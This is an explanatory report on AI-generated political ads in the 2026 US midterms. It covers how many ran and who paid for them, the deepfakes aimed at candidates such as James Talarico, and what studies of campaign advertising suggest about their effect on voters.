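# AI-generated political ads in the 2026 US midterms and their effect on voters

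## What AI-generated political ads are and what was claimed about them

AI-generated political ads are campaign advertisements made wholly or partly with generative AI, software that produces pictures, video or speech on request. Candidates, parties and outside groups (organisations, such as super PACs, that buy election ads independently of a candidate's campaign) ran many of them before the US midterm elections of November 3, 2026. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) put the spending at more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 cycle. Later in November, NPR, the American public radio network, reported that the ads had not swayed voters.

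The Singapore broadcaster CNA was more careful. The words "did not seem to" in its headline, *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026), leave room for an effect that nobody noticed. CNA's claim is also about elections, whereas NPR's report was about voters. The claim about elections is much easier to satisfy, because an ad can change the minds of several thousand people without changing who wins. CNA's experts added that the real harm may lie in deeper divisions and weaker trust. If they are right, the ads did have an effect, but it doesn't show in the vote count.

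Ten days before the vote, *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Leal, 2026) described the ads' electoral and social impact as yet to be seen. CNA published its article nine days after the vote. Nobody could have matched records of who saw an ad with records of who voted in the 19 days between the two articles. A verdict reached that quickly has to rest on earlier experiments, polls or expert judgement, which differ a good deal in what they can establish.

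### What counts as an AI-generated ad

The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks American election advertising, counts any ad "generated or enhanced" with AI tools as an AI ad (*At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). This definition covers ads that use very different amounts of AI. A Maryland ad for the Democratic House candidate Harry Dunn has a single brief AI-made shot, of men in suits throwing golden basketballs at a carnival game. An ad by Burt Jones, a Republican candidate for governor of Georgia, was made entirely with AI and shows his opponent shovelling money into a furnace. *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026), from the news site Axios, describes both, along with a Texas ad in which the Democrat Jasmine Crockett used AI to enlarge a crowd.

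AI can also supply only the voice. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We looked at 78 election deepfakes* describes a California candidate with laryngitis who typed his messages and had a clone of his own voice read them to voters. He told them what he was doing.

A deepfake is a narrower category of synthetic video or audio that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do. James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Texas, was a frequent target. In March the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's campaign arm for Senate races, released a video of a synthetic Talarico reciting his old social media posts. Axios noted that the posts were real but that Talarico had never read them out. His Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, later released a similar ad that altered some of Talarico's wording and took some remarks out of context, according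 to Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026). A third ad, from a pro-Trump group called Citizens for Sanity, put Talarico in a dress and had him sing about transgender children.

Whether an ad is a deepfake and whether it deceives anyone are separate questions. The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* reported that critics called Crockett's crowd misleading, though it impersonated nobody. In a Kentucky primary, opponents of the Republican congressman Thomas Massie ran a deepfake of him in a romance with two left-wing Democrats, Ilhan Omar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Some of the footage looked real, but the ad opened with a disclosure label saying it was made with AI, and it was billed as satirical. The videos circulated in support of Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, were obviously cartoons. The Senate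 committee's Talarico ad is the hardest to classify because it paired accurate words with false pictures.

Campaigns argue over whether an ad is satire or deception because many states treat satire more leniently. In New York, Democrats asked election officials to investigate an AI ad from the Republican campaign for governor, saying it lacked the label required for deceptive content. The Republican candidate replied that the ad was satire. Daniel Schiff, Kaylyn Schiff and Christina Walker of Purdue University keep a database of political deepfakes. Through the end of 2024, most of its entries were satire, and attempts to damage someone's reputation were the second most common type.

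Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios that negative feelings about a public figure may persist after people recognise the footage as synthetic. Ordinary political cartoons presumably also affect viewers who know they are looking at caricature. Evidence that few voters mistook the ads for real footage would therefore not show whether the ads influenced voters.

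The breadth of the category also makes AI ads hard to count. Michael Franz, a co-director of the Wesleyan Media Project, said in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) that his team catches the obvious deepfakes but misses less obvious uses. Any conclusion about "AI ads" therefore applies mostly to conspicuous ones. Hundreds of ads may include synthetic street scenes behind a narrator that no one has counted.

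### What an ad is meant to do

"Sway" usually means changing votes. Researchers call this the persuasion effect, meaning the change in vote choice or in a candidate's rating caused by seeing an ad. They usually give it in percentage points and measure it mainly with survey experiments, which show different ads to randomly chosen respondents and compare their answers. Field experiments, which randomly assign real campaign messages to people or places and compare what those people later do, are more realistic but harder to run.

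Some ads aim at turnout instead, and their turnout effect (the change in the share of people who vote) can be positive or negative. An attack ad may persuade a voter to stay home without changing which candidate that voter prefers. A survey that measures only candidate preference will miss this effect.

Campaigns already use AI to draft fundraising emails and tailor appeals to particular donors. Schneier and Sanders (2024), in *The apocalypse that wasn't*, observed that the impact of such tools is notoriously hard to measure and that consultants are cagey about what works. An ad can pay for itself without persuading any undecided voters if committed supporters see it and donate.

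The fourth goal is attention, which may matter most for a little-known candidate. Pratt became prominent partly through widely shared AI videos of himself and his opponents in comic-book scenes, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*. Fans made many of the videos and Pratt passed them on, so the campaign got much of that exposure for free, and it would not appear in a count of ad spending. News reports about an outrageous deepfake also show it to more people at no cost to the campaign.

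A finding about one of these goals is weak evidence about the others. The November claim was only about votes, but a campaign manager deciding whether to buy another AI ad would also care about donations and airtime.

### The election of November 3, 2026

All 435 House seats and 35 of the 100 Senate seats were up for election in the first nationwide vote of President Donald Trump's second term. Republicans held the Senate 53 to 47, so Democrats needed a net gain of four seats for a majority. They flipped seven, according to Scott (2026) in the pro-Democratic newsletter *DemDaily*: Iowa, Kansas, Maine, North Carolina, Ohio, South Carolina and Texas. That gave them at least 54 seats, with Alaska and Mississippi still undecided three days after the vote. In Texas, Talarico beat Paxton. *Democrats Secure Largest House Majority of 21st Century* (Curran, 2026) reports that Democrats had secured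 258 House seats by November 22, with four races uncalled. This was a gain of 44 and their largest majority since the 1992 election. Democrats also took several governorships from Republicans.

Republican-affiliated groups were behind about 90% of the AI-generated ads, by Deck's account, and Republicans lost heavily. This probably helped the claim made in November sound right, but it is weak evidence for it. Nobody knows what the margins would have been without the ads, and a party that lost a race by six points might have lost by seven without them. The ads were also a small part of what voters saw. Advertisers had bought or reserved $11.2 billion of political advertising by late October, according to the tracking firm AdImpact, cited in Hamrick's *What Nearly $12 Billion Couldn't Buy* (2026). If the two counts are comparable, AI-generated ads took less than two cents of every dollar. With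 so little of the spending, even a very effective ad format would have an effect that is hard to detect in a national result.

### The earlier verdict on 2024

People had feared AI in elections for some time, and had already dismissed the fear as overblown once before. In Argentina's 2023 presidential race, both major candidates used AI to make posters and videos. Days before Slovakia's election that year, a fake recording went viral in which a liberal party leader seemed to discuss rigging the vote. Schneier and Sanders mention both cases and thought it unclear whether such fakes had any real effect.

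In the best-known American case, New Hampshire voters received an automated phone call in January 2024 in which a voice resembling President Joe Biden's told them not to vote in the Democratic primary. A political consultant had asked a New Orleans street magician to make the audio, which the magician said took 20 minutes and cost $1. Within days the Federal Communications Commission banned AI-generated voices in such calls, and by the end of the year the consultant faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. In *'Not the AI election'*, a review for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Tuquero (2024) pointed out that the call stood out partly because nobody repeated it. To Schneier and Sanders, the call did not appear to make much difference to the primary.

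The expected flood of AI misinformation did not come in 2024. Paul Barrett of New York University told Tuquero that it "was not 'the AI election'", because people who wanted to mislead voters could do so without AI. They used text posts, pictures taken out of context and "cheap fakes", which are real footage edited deceptively with ordinary tools. Politicians also dismissed real evidence as AI-generated. Trump falsely claimed that AI had generated a photographed crowd of Kamala Harris's supporters, and Mark Robinson, then running for governor of North Carolina, blamed AI when CNN reported offensive comments he had made on a pornography forum. Researchers use the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit politicians gain when they escape real, damaging evidence by calling it fake.

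Observers disagreed about why the expected flood of AI-generated content had not arrived. Frazier (2025), in *Why AI Did Not Upend the Super Year of Elections*, gave much of the credit to safeguards at AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Schneier and Sanders thought the companies' bans on political use had hardly mattered, because they were poorly enforced and political use was widespread. Frazier's argument relies on the companies' reports about their own products, which is a reason to discount it somewhat.

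Whichever explanation is right, the conclusion about 2024 does not carry over to 2026. It rested largely on the scarcity of deceptive AI content, which was less common than people had feared and mostly repeated existing political stories. It was reasonable to say then that deepfakes had no effect because there were hardly any, but in 2026 the ads ran on television as well as online, with serious money behind them. Anyone who says the 2026 ads failed needs evidence about what happened to people who saw them.

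### No effect, no detected effect, no extra effect

Three different statements can all appear in a headline as "AI ads did not sway voters".

One claim is that the ads had no effect on how people voted. No study can prove that an effect is exactly zero, but a large one can show that it is very likely smaller than, say, half a percentage point, which would be enough for most purposes. There is reason to expect a small effect. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* argues that voters already see so many messages during a campaign that one more makes little difference, whoever or whatever made it. But it accepts that weak and indirect effects are possible, and some experiments have found stronger ones. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a study in the journal *Communication Research* in which deceptive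 clips reduced support for the politicians they targeted, even among viewers who suspected the clips were fake. The claim of no effect therefore looks false as a general statement about deepfakes, though it might still be true of particular ads in a particular race.

A weaker claim is that nobody has detected an effect. The strength of that evidence depends on the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that a study of a given size is likely to pick up. If a survey experiment shows an AI ad to 1,000 people and something neutral to another 1,000, and the vote is about evenly split, the standard error of the difference between the groups is the square root of (0.25/1,000 + 0.25/1,000), or about 2.2 percentage points. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level, the true effect has to be about 2.8 times as large, a little over 6 points. This experiment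 would probably not detect the effect of an ad that moved 3 voters in 100. Detecting a one-point shift would take about 39,000 people in each group. A shift that small still matters in a close race, because each voter who switches from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes.

Often nobody has run even a small study. After the 2024 election, Tech Brew's *What happened to the 'AI election'?* (2024) found little clear-cut evidence that AI had made an impact, and added that some experts thought the full story was not yet known. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* criticised the alarm before that vote for resting on very little evidence. According to its full title, researchers are still working in the dark. Thin evidence weakens confident reassurance as much as it weakened the alarm. CNA's "did not seem to" also reflects a lack of studies,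 rather than a study that found no effect.

The remaining possibility is the comparative claim that AI-generated ads moved voters no more than ordinary ads do. This is compatible with a real effect, even a large one. *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, a summary from Washington University in St. Louis, describes an experiment in which participants scrolled through a Facebook-like feed of real stories about the 2020 Democratic primary. For some of them, the researchers had added an invented scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren, as a deepfake video, audio or text. The video deceived 42% of those who saw it, the audio 44% and the text 42%. The deepfake video therefore had no advantage over text, but it still deceived many viewers. Deceiving people is not the same as changing their votes, but similar reasoning applies to ads. Finding that an AI-generated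 ad has no more effect than an ordinary one reveals little about the size of its effect unless the ordinary ad's effect is known.

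## How many AI ads ran, who paid and what they showed

Almost every published figure on the volume of AI-generated ads in 2026 comes from one list, which the Wesleyan Media Project built up during the campaign. Its totals leave little doubt that spending on the ads reached nine figures and that Republicans paid for most of them. The totals are less reliable for measuring how fast the practice grew, because the project got better at finding the ads while campaigns were making more of them.

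### How the project finds the ads

The list includes ads that disclose their use of AI and ads that journalists or the tracking firm AdImpact have identified as using it. The project's coders also flag ads that look synthetic, and the Wesleyan Media Project team confirms these before adding them. The project uses AdImpact's estimate of what the sponsor spent on running each ad. The list covers broadcast television, digital platforms and connected TV (streaming services and internet-connected devices).

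All of these methods miss some AI ads. No federal rule requires a label, and only 30 states require one (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*). Journalists tend to write about the outrageous ads, and coders miss those where the use of AI is less obvious. The project therefore calls its total a minimum.

In one respect, though, the dollar figures overstate spending on AI material, because they include the full cost of running any ad that contained some. An ad with two seconds of AI-made video counts at its full cost, just like an ad made entirely with AI. Nobody knows how much of what viewers saw was synthetic.

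### The counts from May to November

The Wesleyan Media Project (2026) published its first count on May 28 and updated it in September and October. The ads in the October update had run in 34 states. Greenwood gives the details of that update, as does Rogelberg (2026) in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*.

| Date of count | Ads | Spending | Republican share of ads | Democratic share of ads | Republican share of spending | Ads without an AI label |
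|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 28 | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 18% | not given | 52% |
| September 4 | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 11% | 83% | 69% |
| October 11 | 220 | $137 million | 81% | 12% | 88% | 73% |
| Reported November 12 | not given | $187 million | see below | not given | see below | not given |

The last row comes from Deck, whose one-paragraph item credits Loreben Tuquero of Poynter, a journalism institute, but does not name the project. The newest entry in the 2026 release list of the Wesleyan Media Project (2026) is from October 30 and concerns government ethics, so the $187 million does not come from a post-election release on that list. The amount does look like a later figure from the same database. If it is more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, the 2024 figure was at most about $62,000, which is consistent with the project's own 2024 figure of under $50,000.

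### How much of the growth was real

In May the coders had just started and had not caught up with recent ads. The team was also looking mainly for deepfakes then, but by September it was looking for other AI visuals too. Some ads added to the list over the summer had presumably run in the spring. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the project, told Dale Leal in October that his team was adding ads "virtually every day", though campaigns may have released ads at a different rate than the team identified them.

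The best direct evidence of growth is that 20 of the 33 ads in the May count had premiered since the beginning of April. Premiere dates don't depend on when a coder noticed the ads, but a team that starts looking in the spring will probably find spring ads more easily than ones from the previous autumn.

Labelled ads offer a rough check on how much of the growth came from better detection. Coders can find them by searching for the label, so their number should depend less on how hard the coders were working. The published percentages imply about 16 labelled ads in May, 51 in September and 59 in October. Between May and September, the number of labelled ads roughly tripled while the full list grew fivefold. If labelled ads are a fair guide, the use of AI in ads also about tripled, and better detection accounts for the rest of the list's growth. This would understate the growth in AI use if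 advertisers became less willing to label their ads over the same months.

The share of ads without a label rose from 52% to 73%, but much of that rise probably comes from a change in how the project found ads. The first list relied heavily on labels and news reports, so it was bound to contain too large a share of labelled ads. The coders later added ads that only a person watching closely would catch. The true share of unlabelled ads could well be higher than 73%, because they are the ones the project is most likely to miss.

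Sponsors also spent more on unlabelled ads. In September these made up 69% of the ads and 78% of the spending, an average of about $550,000 per unlabelled ad and $350,000 per labelled one.

Weekly spending rose much more in the autumn than the number of new ads did. The project added about 9 ads a week to its list between May and September, and about 11 a week from then until October 11. Recorded spending averaged about $4 million a week in the first period and about $11 million in the second. If the November figure belongs to the same series, spending reached about $15 million a week in the final weeks.

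Advertisers spend most of their political money in the autumn, however, whatever the format. They spent nearly $500 million on Senate races alone between September 8 and 27. They spent another $463 million in the following two weeks, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). In those five weeks they spent about as much on Senate races as they had from January 2025 to early August 2026. The late rise in AI spending therefore owes a good deal to the election calendar, and does not show that campaigns bought more AI ads because they had seen them work.

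### Can the 2024 figure be trusted?

The project found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in the 2024 cycle, an amount Ridout described to Rogelberg as "about zero". Advertisers had spent more than $10 billion on that election by November 1, according to MPR News' *More than $10 billion has been spent on ads* (2024), so the AI ads the project found accounted for less than $1 of every $200,000 spent.

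The 2024 figure is almost certainly a large undercount. In May 2026 the project described its AI tracking as "a new line of analysis", so its 2024 search was probably less thorough. Other researchers who looked at the time found the work very slow. A New York University team, whose project Brookings described, searched the ad archives of Meta and Google by hand for a small grey line that read "digitally created". The team could not filter for the label because the archives left it out of the data that users can export. It found 71 examples of AI use in political communication. The national press had already covered many of them, and some were social media posts or phone calls rather than paid ads.

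The multiple of 3,000 is therefore unreliable, because the 2024 total is so small and uncertain. The finding that spending rose is much more reliable. Even if the project missed 99% of AI ad spending in 2024, and the true amount was $5 million, spending in 2026 would still have been 37 times as high, not counting any ads the project missed that year.

### Who paid

Republican candidates and groups sponsored about four of every five ads on the list from September onwards. Independent candidates and issue groups sponsored the ads that came from neither party's side. The Republican share of spending rose as the election approached, and Republicans accounted for roughly 95% of the spending the project added between its September and October counts.

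Democrats made fewer AI ads than Republicans, but in September they were spending more on each one. Pro-Democratic sponsors had 11% of the ads and 14% of the spending, or about $620,000 per ad, compared with about $510,000 per Republican ad. By October, the Republican average had risen to about $680,000, while the average for all other sponsors was under $400,000.

Deck said that 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups, but that figure is probably their share of spending. In the October count, they accounted for 81% of ads and 88% of spending. For their share of ads to reach 90%, the project would have had to find about 200 more ads in the last weeks, all of them Republican, which would have nearly doubled its list. For their share of spending to reach 90%, the late spending only had to be about as Republican as the spending added in September and early October.

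Republicans were spending more on advertising overall, but not by nearly enough to explain the gap. In Senate races they had 58% of the ad money in the two weeks to October 11. Ridout's explanation is that Republican voters are more likely to respond neutrally or favourably to AI-generated ads, because leaders such as Trump have backed the industry. The measured gap may be too large, because the project would have missed more Democratic ads if Democrats used AI mostly for inconspicuous background shots. But Greenwood cites a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, a trade body, in which more Republicans than Democrats reported using AI every day, so at least part of the difference is probably real.

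Spending totals also overstate how often people saw the Republican ads. Ridout pointed out that Republicans relied more on outside groups, which pay more per airing. In the same two weeks, Republican ads made up 58% of Senate ad spending but 54% of broadcast airings.

It is less clear how much of the AI money came from candidates and how much from outside groups, because the September release sorts sponsors only by party. The best-known ads came from both. Outside groups dominated Senate advertising generally, and in Texas they paid for 77% of it in the two weeks to October 11. Ken Paxton's own campaign spent less than $1 million of the $96 million total there, yet its AI-generated ads of James Talarico were among the most discussed of the year, so the attention an ad gets is a poor guide to the money behind it. The Citizens for Sanity video of Talarico singing had millions of views online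 (Tuquero, 2026, *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions*), and free sharing, which the spending counts leave out, may also have helped it.

In some of the early ads, Republicans attacked one another in primaries in Kentucky and Georgia. Some of the $80 million in the September count, 43% of the final total, therefore paid for ads in contests that ended long before November 3. Using the full $187 million to judge whether the ads worked in the general election would overstate how much campaigns spent on it.

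### AI ads as a share of all election advertising

AI ads accounted for a far smaller share of midterm ad spending than the nearly one quarter reported in *Political Candidates Spending An Obscene Amount of Money on AI-Generated Election Slop* (Wilkins, 2026). Advertisers had already spent $2.98 billion on House, Senate and governor's races by August 9, according to an August release from the Wesleyan Media Project (2026). A quarter of that would be about $750 million, more than five times the AI ad spending the project had found by mid-October.

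The earlier figure of less than two cents in every dollar is much closer to correct. The share is 1.6% if the total is $11.6 billion, which is AdImpact's projection for all political advertising. The projection comes from an update advertised on AdImpact's page *Republicans Hold Aired Spend Advantage in Senate Battlegrounds*.

That share is somewhat too low, because AdImpact's total covers all political advertising, including radio and cable, while the project says its AI count covers only broadcast, connected TV and digital. A fairer comparison uses the project's own totals for those three media in House, Senate and governor's races, where nearly all the prominent AI ads ran. About 86% of the money in those races went to those media.

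In May, AI ads accounted for a little over 1% of that money. By the September count, advertisers had spent just under $80 million on AI ads. That is 3.1% of the $2.56 billion they had spent in the three media by August 9, the closest date with a comparable total, but the true share was lower because the AI count runs almost four weeks longer.

As of October, AI ads made up at most 4% of ad spending. This estimate adds Senate spending from September 8 to October 11 to the August total and again keeps 86%, which gives about $3.4 billion. That total leaves out two months of House and governor's advertising and a month of Senate advertising, so the real share was probably closer to 3%. Calculating the share for the whole cycle would require totals for all three kinds of race through November 3.

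If AI-generated ads worked twice as well as ordinary ones, replacing 3% of ordinary advertising with them would have had the same effect as a 3% increase in everyone's ad budget. But the AI share must have been much higher in some races than in others, and undetected AI use would raise it everywhere. In the consultants' survey, 83% of political professionals said they used AI tools for work at least once a week, up from 59% a year earlier. Much of that use was for scripts, data analysis and fundraising emails, but some AI-generated material presumably appeared in ads without anyone noticing.

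### What the ads showed

The ads that journalists described fall into a few kinds, with some overlap. The September release does not sort the ads by content, so it is unclear how common each kind was.

The most contentious kind makes an opponent appear to say or do something. In an ad from Paxton's campaign, a realistic Talarico sits at a desk rewriting the Book of Genesis and announces that "God was nonbinary". He ends by drawing his own face, wearing a crown, in crayon on an open Bible. Rogelberg calls the monologue fabricated, while Dale Leal writes that it quotes things Talarico did say and puts them in an unbelievable setting. A notice about AI appears 20 seconds in. The project presumably counts the ad as labelled, just as it would if the ad had opened with the notice.

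A second common technique is guilt by association. Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that AI let Republicans show their opponents beside polarising Democrats such as Hillary Clinton or Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Some ads targeted Republicans. One in the Maine governor's race showed Barack Obama patting a Republican candidate on the back while the candidate held a pile of cash, and the Kentucky ad that invented a romance for Thomas Massie used the same technique.

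Other ads are closer to cartoons. In Georgia, AI-generated ads showed Republican candidates shooting guns and fighting each other, according to The Donut (2026). Few viewers could have mistaken these for news footage. The Citizens for Sanity video combines caricature with impersonation by putting Talarico in the Julie Andrews role in a parody of *The Sound of Music*.

Some candidates used AI to promote themselves. Andrew Cuomo, running for mayor of New York in 2025, appeared in an ad as a subway conductor, a stockbroker and other workers. Jasmine Crockett's enlarged crowd in Texas was also meant to flatter the candidate rather than damage an opponent.

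The least noticeable use of AI in these ads, and possibly the most common, is as a cheap replacement for stock footage, such as the handshake Rogelberg gives as an example. These shots don't portray anything a real person said or did, and viewers have little reason to wonder where they came from.

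## How much ordinary political ads move voters

People who have just watched a campaign ad are typically one or two percentage points more likely to back the candidate it favours than people who have not. Most of that difference seems to fade within weeks. An AI-generated ad that worked as well as an ordinary one would therefore have little effect on an election result, and many studies would be too small to detect its effect on voters.

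### What people say just after watching

In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020), the political scientists Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 ads from the 2016 presidential race during the campaign. In each of 29 weeks, they recruited 1,000 or 2,000 Americans through the polling firm YouGov and randomly assigned them to watch either one or two campaign ads or, as a control, a car insurance ad. Across 59 experiments and 34,000 people, the campaign ads moved vote intention in the intended direction by an average of 0.7 points, with a standard error of 0.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The ads also changed candidates' ratings by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, a tiny shift but a statistically significant one given the study's size.

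The researchers also found little evidence that effects were much larger for particular kinds of ads or viewers. Attack ads worked about as well as positive ones, and ads from outside groups about as well as ads from candidates. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded by similar amounts.

Campaigns run tests like these before deciding which ads to air, and usually keep the results private. For *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (2024), Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues obtained the archive of one testing company, Swayable, for the 2018 and 2020 elections. It contained 146 experiments on 617 ads, with more than 500,000 respondents. The researchers had every test of a video meant to win votes for a candidate, so campaigns could not leave out the ads that failed. Control groups watched a public service announcement on a topic such as smoking.

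| Races | People per ad | Average effect on vote choice | 95% confidence interval | Spread of true effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, below president | 479 | 2.3 points | 1.6 to 2.9 | 1.4 points |
| 2020, below president | 348 | 1.2 points | 0.9 to 1.5 | 0.5 points |
| 2020, president | 717 | 0.8 points | 0.7 to 1.0 | 0.3 points |

The last column gives the standard deviation of the ads' effects after removing random noise. The 2018 figure is the corrected one from *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*. The standard deviation is roughly half the average effect, so an ad can easily be 50% more or less effective than a typical one. The 2018 average is the least reliable of the three because the analysis leaves out "no opinion" answers, which the control group chose more often than people who had seen an ad.

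The 2020 figure for presidential ads is almost the same as the 2016 one. Only the 2020 figure is statistically significant, because Hewitt and colleagues had about nine times as many respondents for presidential ads. This difference in significance does not mean that the two studies disagree.

Research assistants also coded each ad for its tone, emotional appeal, messenger, production quality and other features that consultants or academics expect to matter. None of these features, including production quality, consistently predicted an ad's effect on vote choice. This is a reason to doubt that AI would reliably make ads much more or less persuasive.

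The best estimates of an ordinary ad's effect come mostly from Democratic advertising, but Republicans sponsored about four-fifths of the AI-generated ads that the Wesleyan Media Project found in 2026. Swayable's clients in the archive were all Democratic or left-leaning, and most of the ads in the 2016 study attacked Trump.

### Television ads and actual votes

*The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) compares county election returns with the number of ads each side aired on broadcast television in the last two months of the campaign. It covers more than 4,500 races between 2000 and 2018. Campaigns don't place ads at random, so the stricter of its two methods compares neighbouring counties in the same state that belong to different television markets. People on either side of the border tend to be similar but see different numbers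 of ads. In presidential races, a simple comparison of counties gives an effect almost nine times as large as this border comparison does.

The table shows how many points of vote share a party gained by airing ads 100 more times than its opponent. The estimates for all counties adjust for each county's usual vote and for statewide trends.

| Office | All counties | Border counties |
|---|---|---|
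| President | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Senate | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Governor | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| House | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| State attorney general | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| State treasurer | 0.34 | 0.35 |

These numbers are far smaller than the survey results. Sides and colleagues estimate that each airing in the 2012 presidential race reached 3% or 4% of the potential audience. If Senate ads reach similar audiences, 100 airings show the average person an ad three or four times, and each viewing has an effect of between 0.01 and 0.02 percentage points. Hewitt and colleagues, who calibrate their own simulations to this television study, likewise put the effect in the field at about a hundredth of the effect in a survey. People in a survey have to watch the ad and answer questions minutes later, while people at home may ignore it and have time to forget it before they vote.

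Ads have small effects, but they can still be worth buying, especially in a close race. Sides and colleagues put the cost of gaining one vote at about $365 in presidential races, $200 in Senate races and $125 in races for governor. They estimate that a Senate candidate who outspends an opponent by $2 million on television gains about 10,000 votes, which would have decided several recent races.

At the Senate price, the $187 million that sponsors reportedly spent on AI-generated ads in 2026 would have gained about 935,000 votes if the ads worked as well as ordinary ones. The real number would probably be lower, because some of the money went to primaries and airtime presumably costs more now than in 2018. Across the 34 states where the ads had run by October, 935,000 votes would average fewer than 30,000 per state. That could decide a close race or two but would be very hard to see in the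 national result.

### Field experiments near zero

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) pooled 40 existing field experiments on mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising, and added nine new studies of door-to-door canvassing. In the existing experiments, contact within two months of a general election moved vote choice by an average of 0.13 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.29 to 0.55). Taken literally, that is about one person persuaded for every 800 contacted. Kalla and Broockman regard this as zero, and their new studies also averaged zero.

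Kalla and Broockman's result is compatible with the television study, since an effect of a few hundredths of a point fits inside their confidence interval. They had only two television experiments from the last two months of a general election, and the narrower of the two confidence intervals ran from −2.2 to 1.4 points. Neither experiment could have detected the effect that Sides and colleagues found. Kalla and Broockman acknowledge that the evidence on television and online ads is thinner than the evidence on other kinds of contact, so the county returns are the better guide to the effect of television ads.

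Some pollsters and campaigners think field experiments find such small effects because they show people too few ads. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, addressed this objection by testing a whole advertising campaign. Over eight months in 2020, the left-leaning non-profit Acronym spent $8.9 million on social media ads against Trump in five battleground states and withheld them from a randomly chosen control group. People in the treatment group received an average of 754 ad impressions. Their turnout was 0.06 percentage points lower than the control group's, a difference well within the range of chance.

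That average combines two small effects in opposite directions. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump. The difference between the two groups was barely statistically significant. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, from January 2026, argues more broadly that researchers who report only averages can miss effects on the people a campaign targeted. Aggarwal and colleagues could not tell whether the ads also changed anyone's choice of candidate, because voter files record only who voted.

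In *Does digital advertising affect vote choice?*, Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomly assigned Florida ZIP codes to receive Facebook and Instagram ads during the 2018 midterms. People saw the ads more than 1.1 million times, but only about one view in eleven was of a full ad. The estimated effect on the Democratic vote was very small.

In another experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues removed political ads from some users' feeds for the six weeks before the 2020 election (*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, 2026). Their samples included 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. They detected no effect on candidates' ratings, turnout, donations, political knowledge or polarisation. Most presidential ads on the two platforms went to the party's own supporters, and the most common kind was the fundraising appeal, which is unlikely to change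 a committed supporter's vote.

The ads may also have had an effect too small for the experiment to detect. In a brief for the Cato Institute, the researchers put the upper limit at 30 net votes per $1,000 of additional spending, compared with an estimate of 6 for television. Online ads could therefore have been up to five times as cost-effective as television ads. The upper limit for donations was $2,208 per $1,000 spent, so the ads might have raised more than they cost.

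Political messages from people whom viewers choose to follow may influence them more than paid ads do. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) describes a field experiment during the 2024 elections in which creators' posts changed policy attitudes and opinions of the parties. The changes were modest but larger than those usually found in experiments with online political ads. Fan-made AI videos like those Spencer Pratt shared may work more like creators' posts than paid ads. If so, studies of advertising would underestimate their effect.

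### Why the effects are small

Party loyalty leaves ads with few people to persuade. Most Americans already agree with their own party on the issues they care about, so learning more about a candidate rarely gives them a reason to switch sides, Kalla and Broockman argue. By the last weeks of a campaign, voters have also had many chances to hear each candidate's main arguments in the news. An ad can bring an issue to mind, but this has little effect once the two sides are competing to promote different issues.

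The two sides' ads also offset each other. In the counties that Sides and colleagues studied, Democrats ran an average of 1,758 Senate ads in the last two months of a campaign and Republicans ran 1,637. The average Democratic advantage was about 120 airings, worth less than a tenth of a point. But offsetting ads can't explain the near-zero results in randomised experiments. If opponents don't know which voters are in the control group, they can't aim their replies only at voters outside it, so any effect should still show up as a difference between the groups.

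Persuasion also fades fast. In one experiment in Kalla and Broockman's review, television ads in a race for governor moved voters by 5.4 points when the effect was measured immediately, but the later estimate was −0.2. In a test of campaign mailers, the estimate fell from 3.0 points to −0.7. The later estimates are imprecise, so an effect of a point or two may have remained in either case. The television study also suggests that effects fade, because ads aired in the summer had no effect on the result while ads in September and October did. If AI-generated ads fade as quickly, much of the nearly $80 million that sponsors had spent on them by September 4 had little chance of changing the November vote, though some of it may have affected primaries.

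### Where ads do more

Ads have more effect when voters know less about the candidates. Most voters have firm opinions about a president they have heard about for years, but the first ad they see about a candidate for state treasurer may be all they ever learn about that candidate. In surveys that Sides and colleagues cite, the share of Americans who could name their governor fell from 87% in 1947 to 66% in 2007. Their estimated effect of 100 extra airings is more than ten times as large for state treasurer as for president. But campaigns buy fewer ads in the smaller races, so the total effect differs much less. Even a shift from an extreme Republican advantage in airings to an extreme Democratic one would move the vote by about half a point in a presidential race, a point in a Senate or House race and a point and a half in a treasurer's race.

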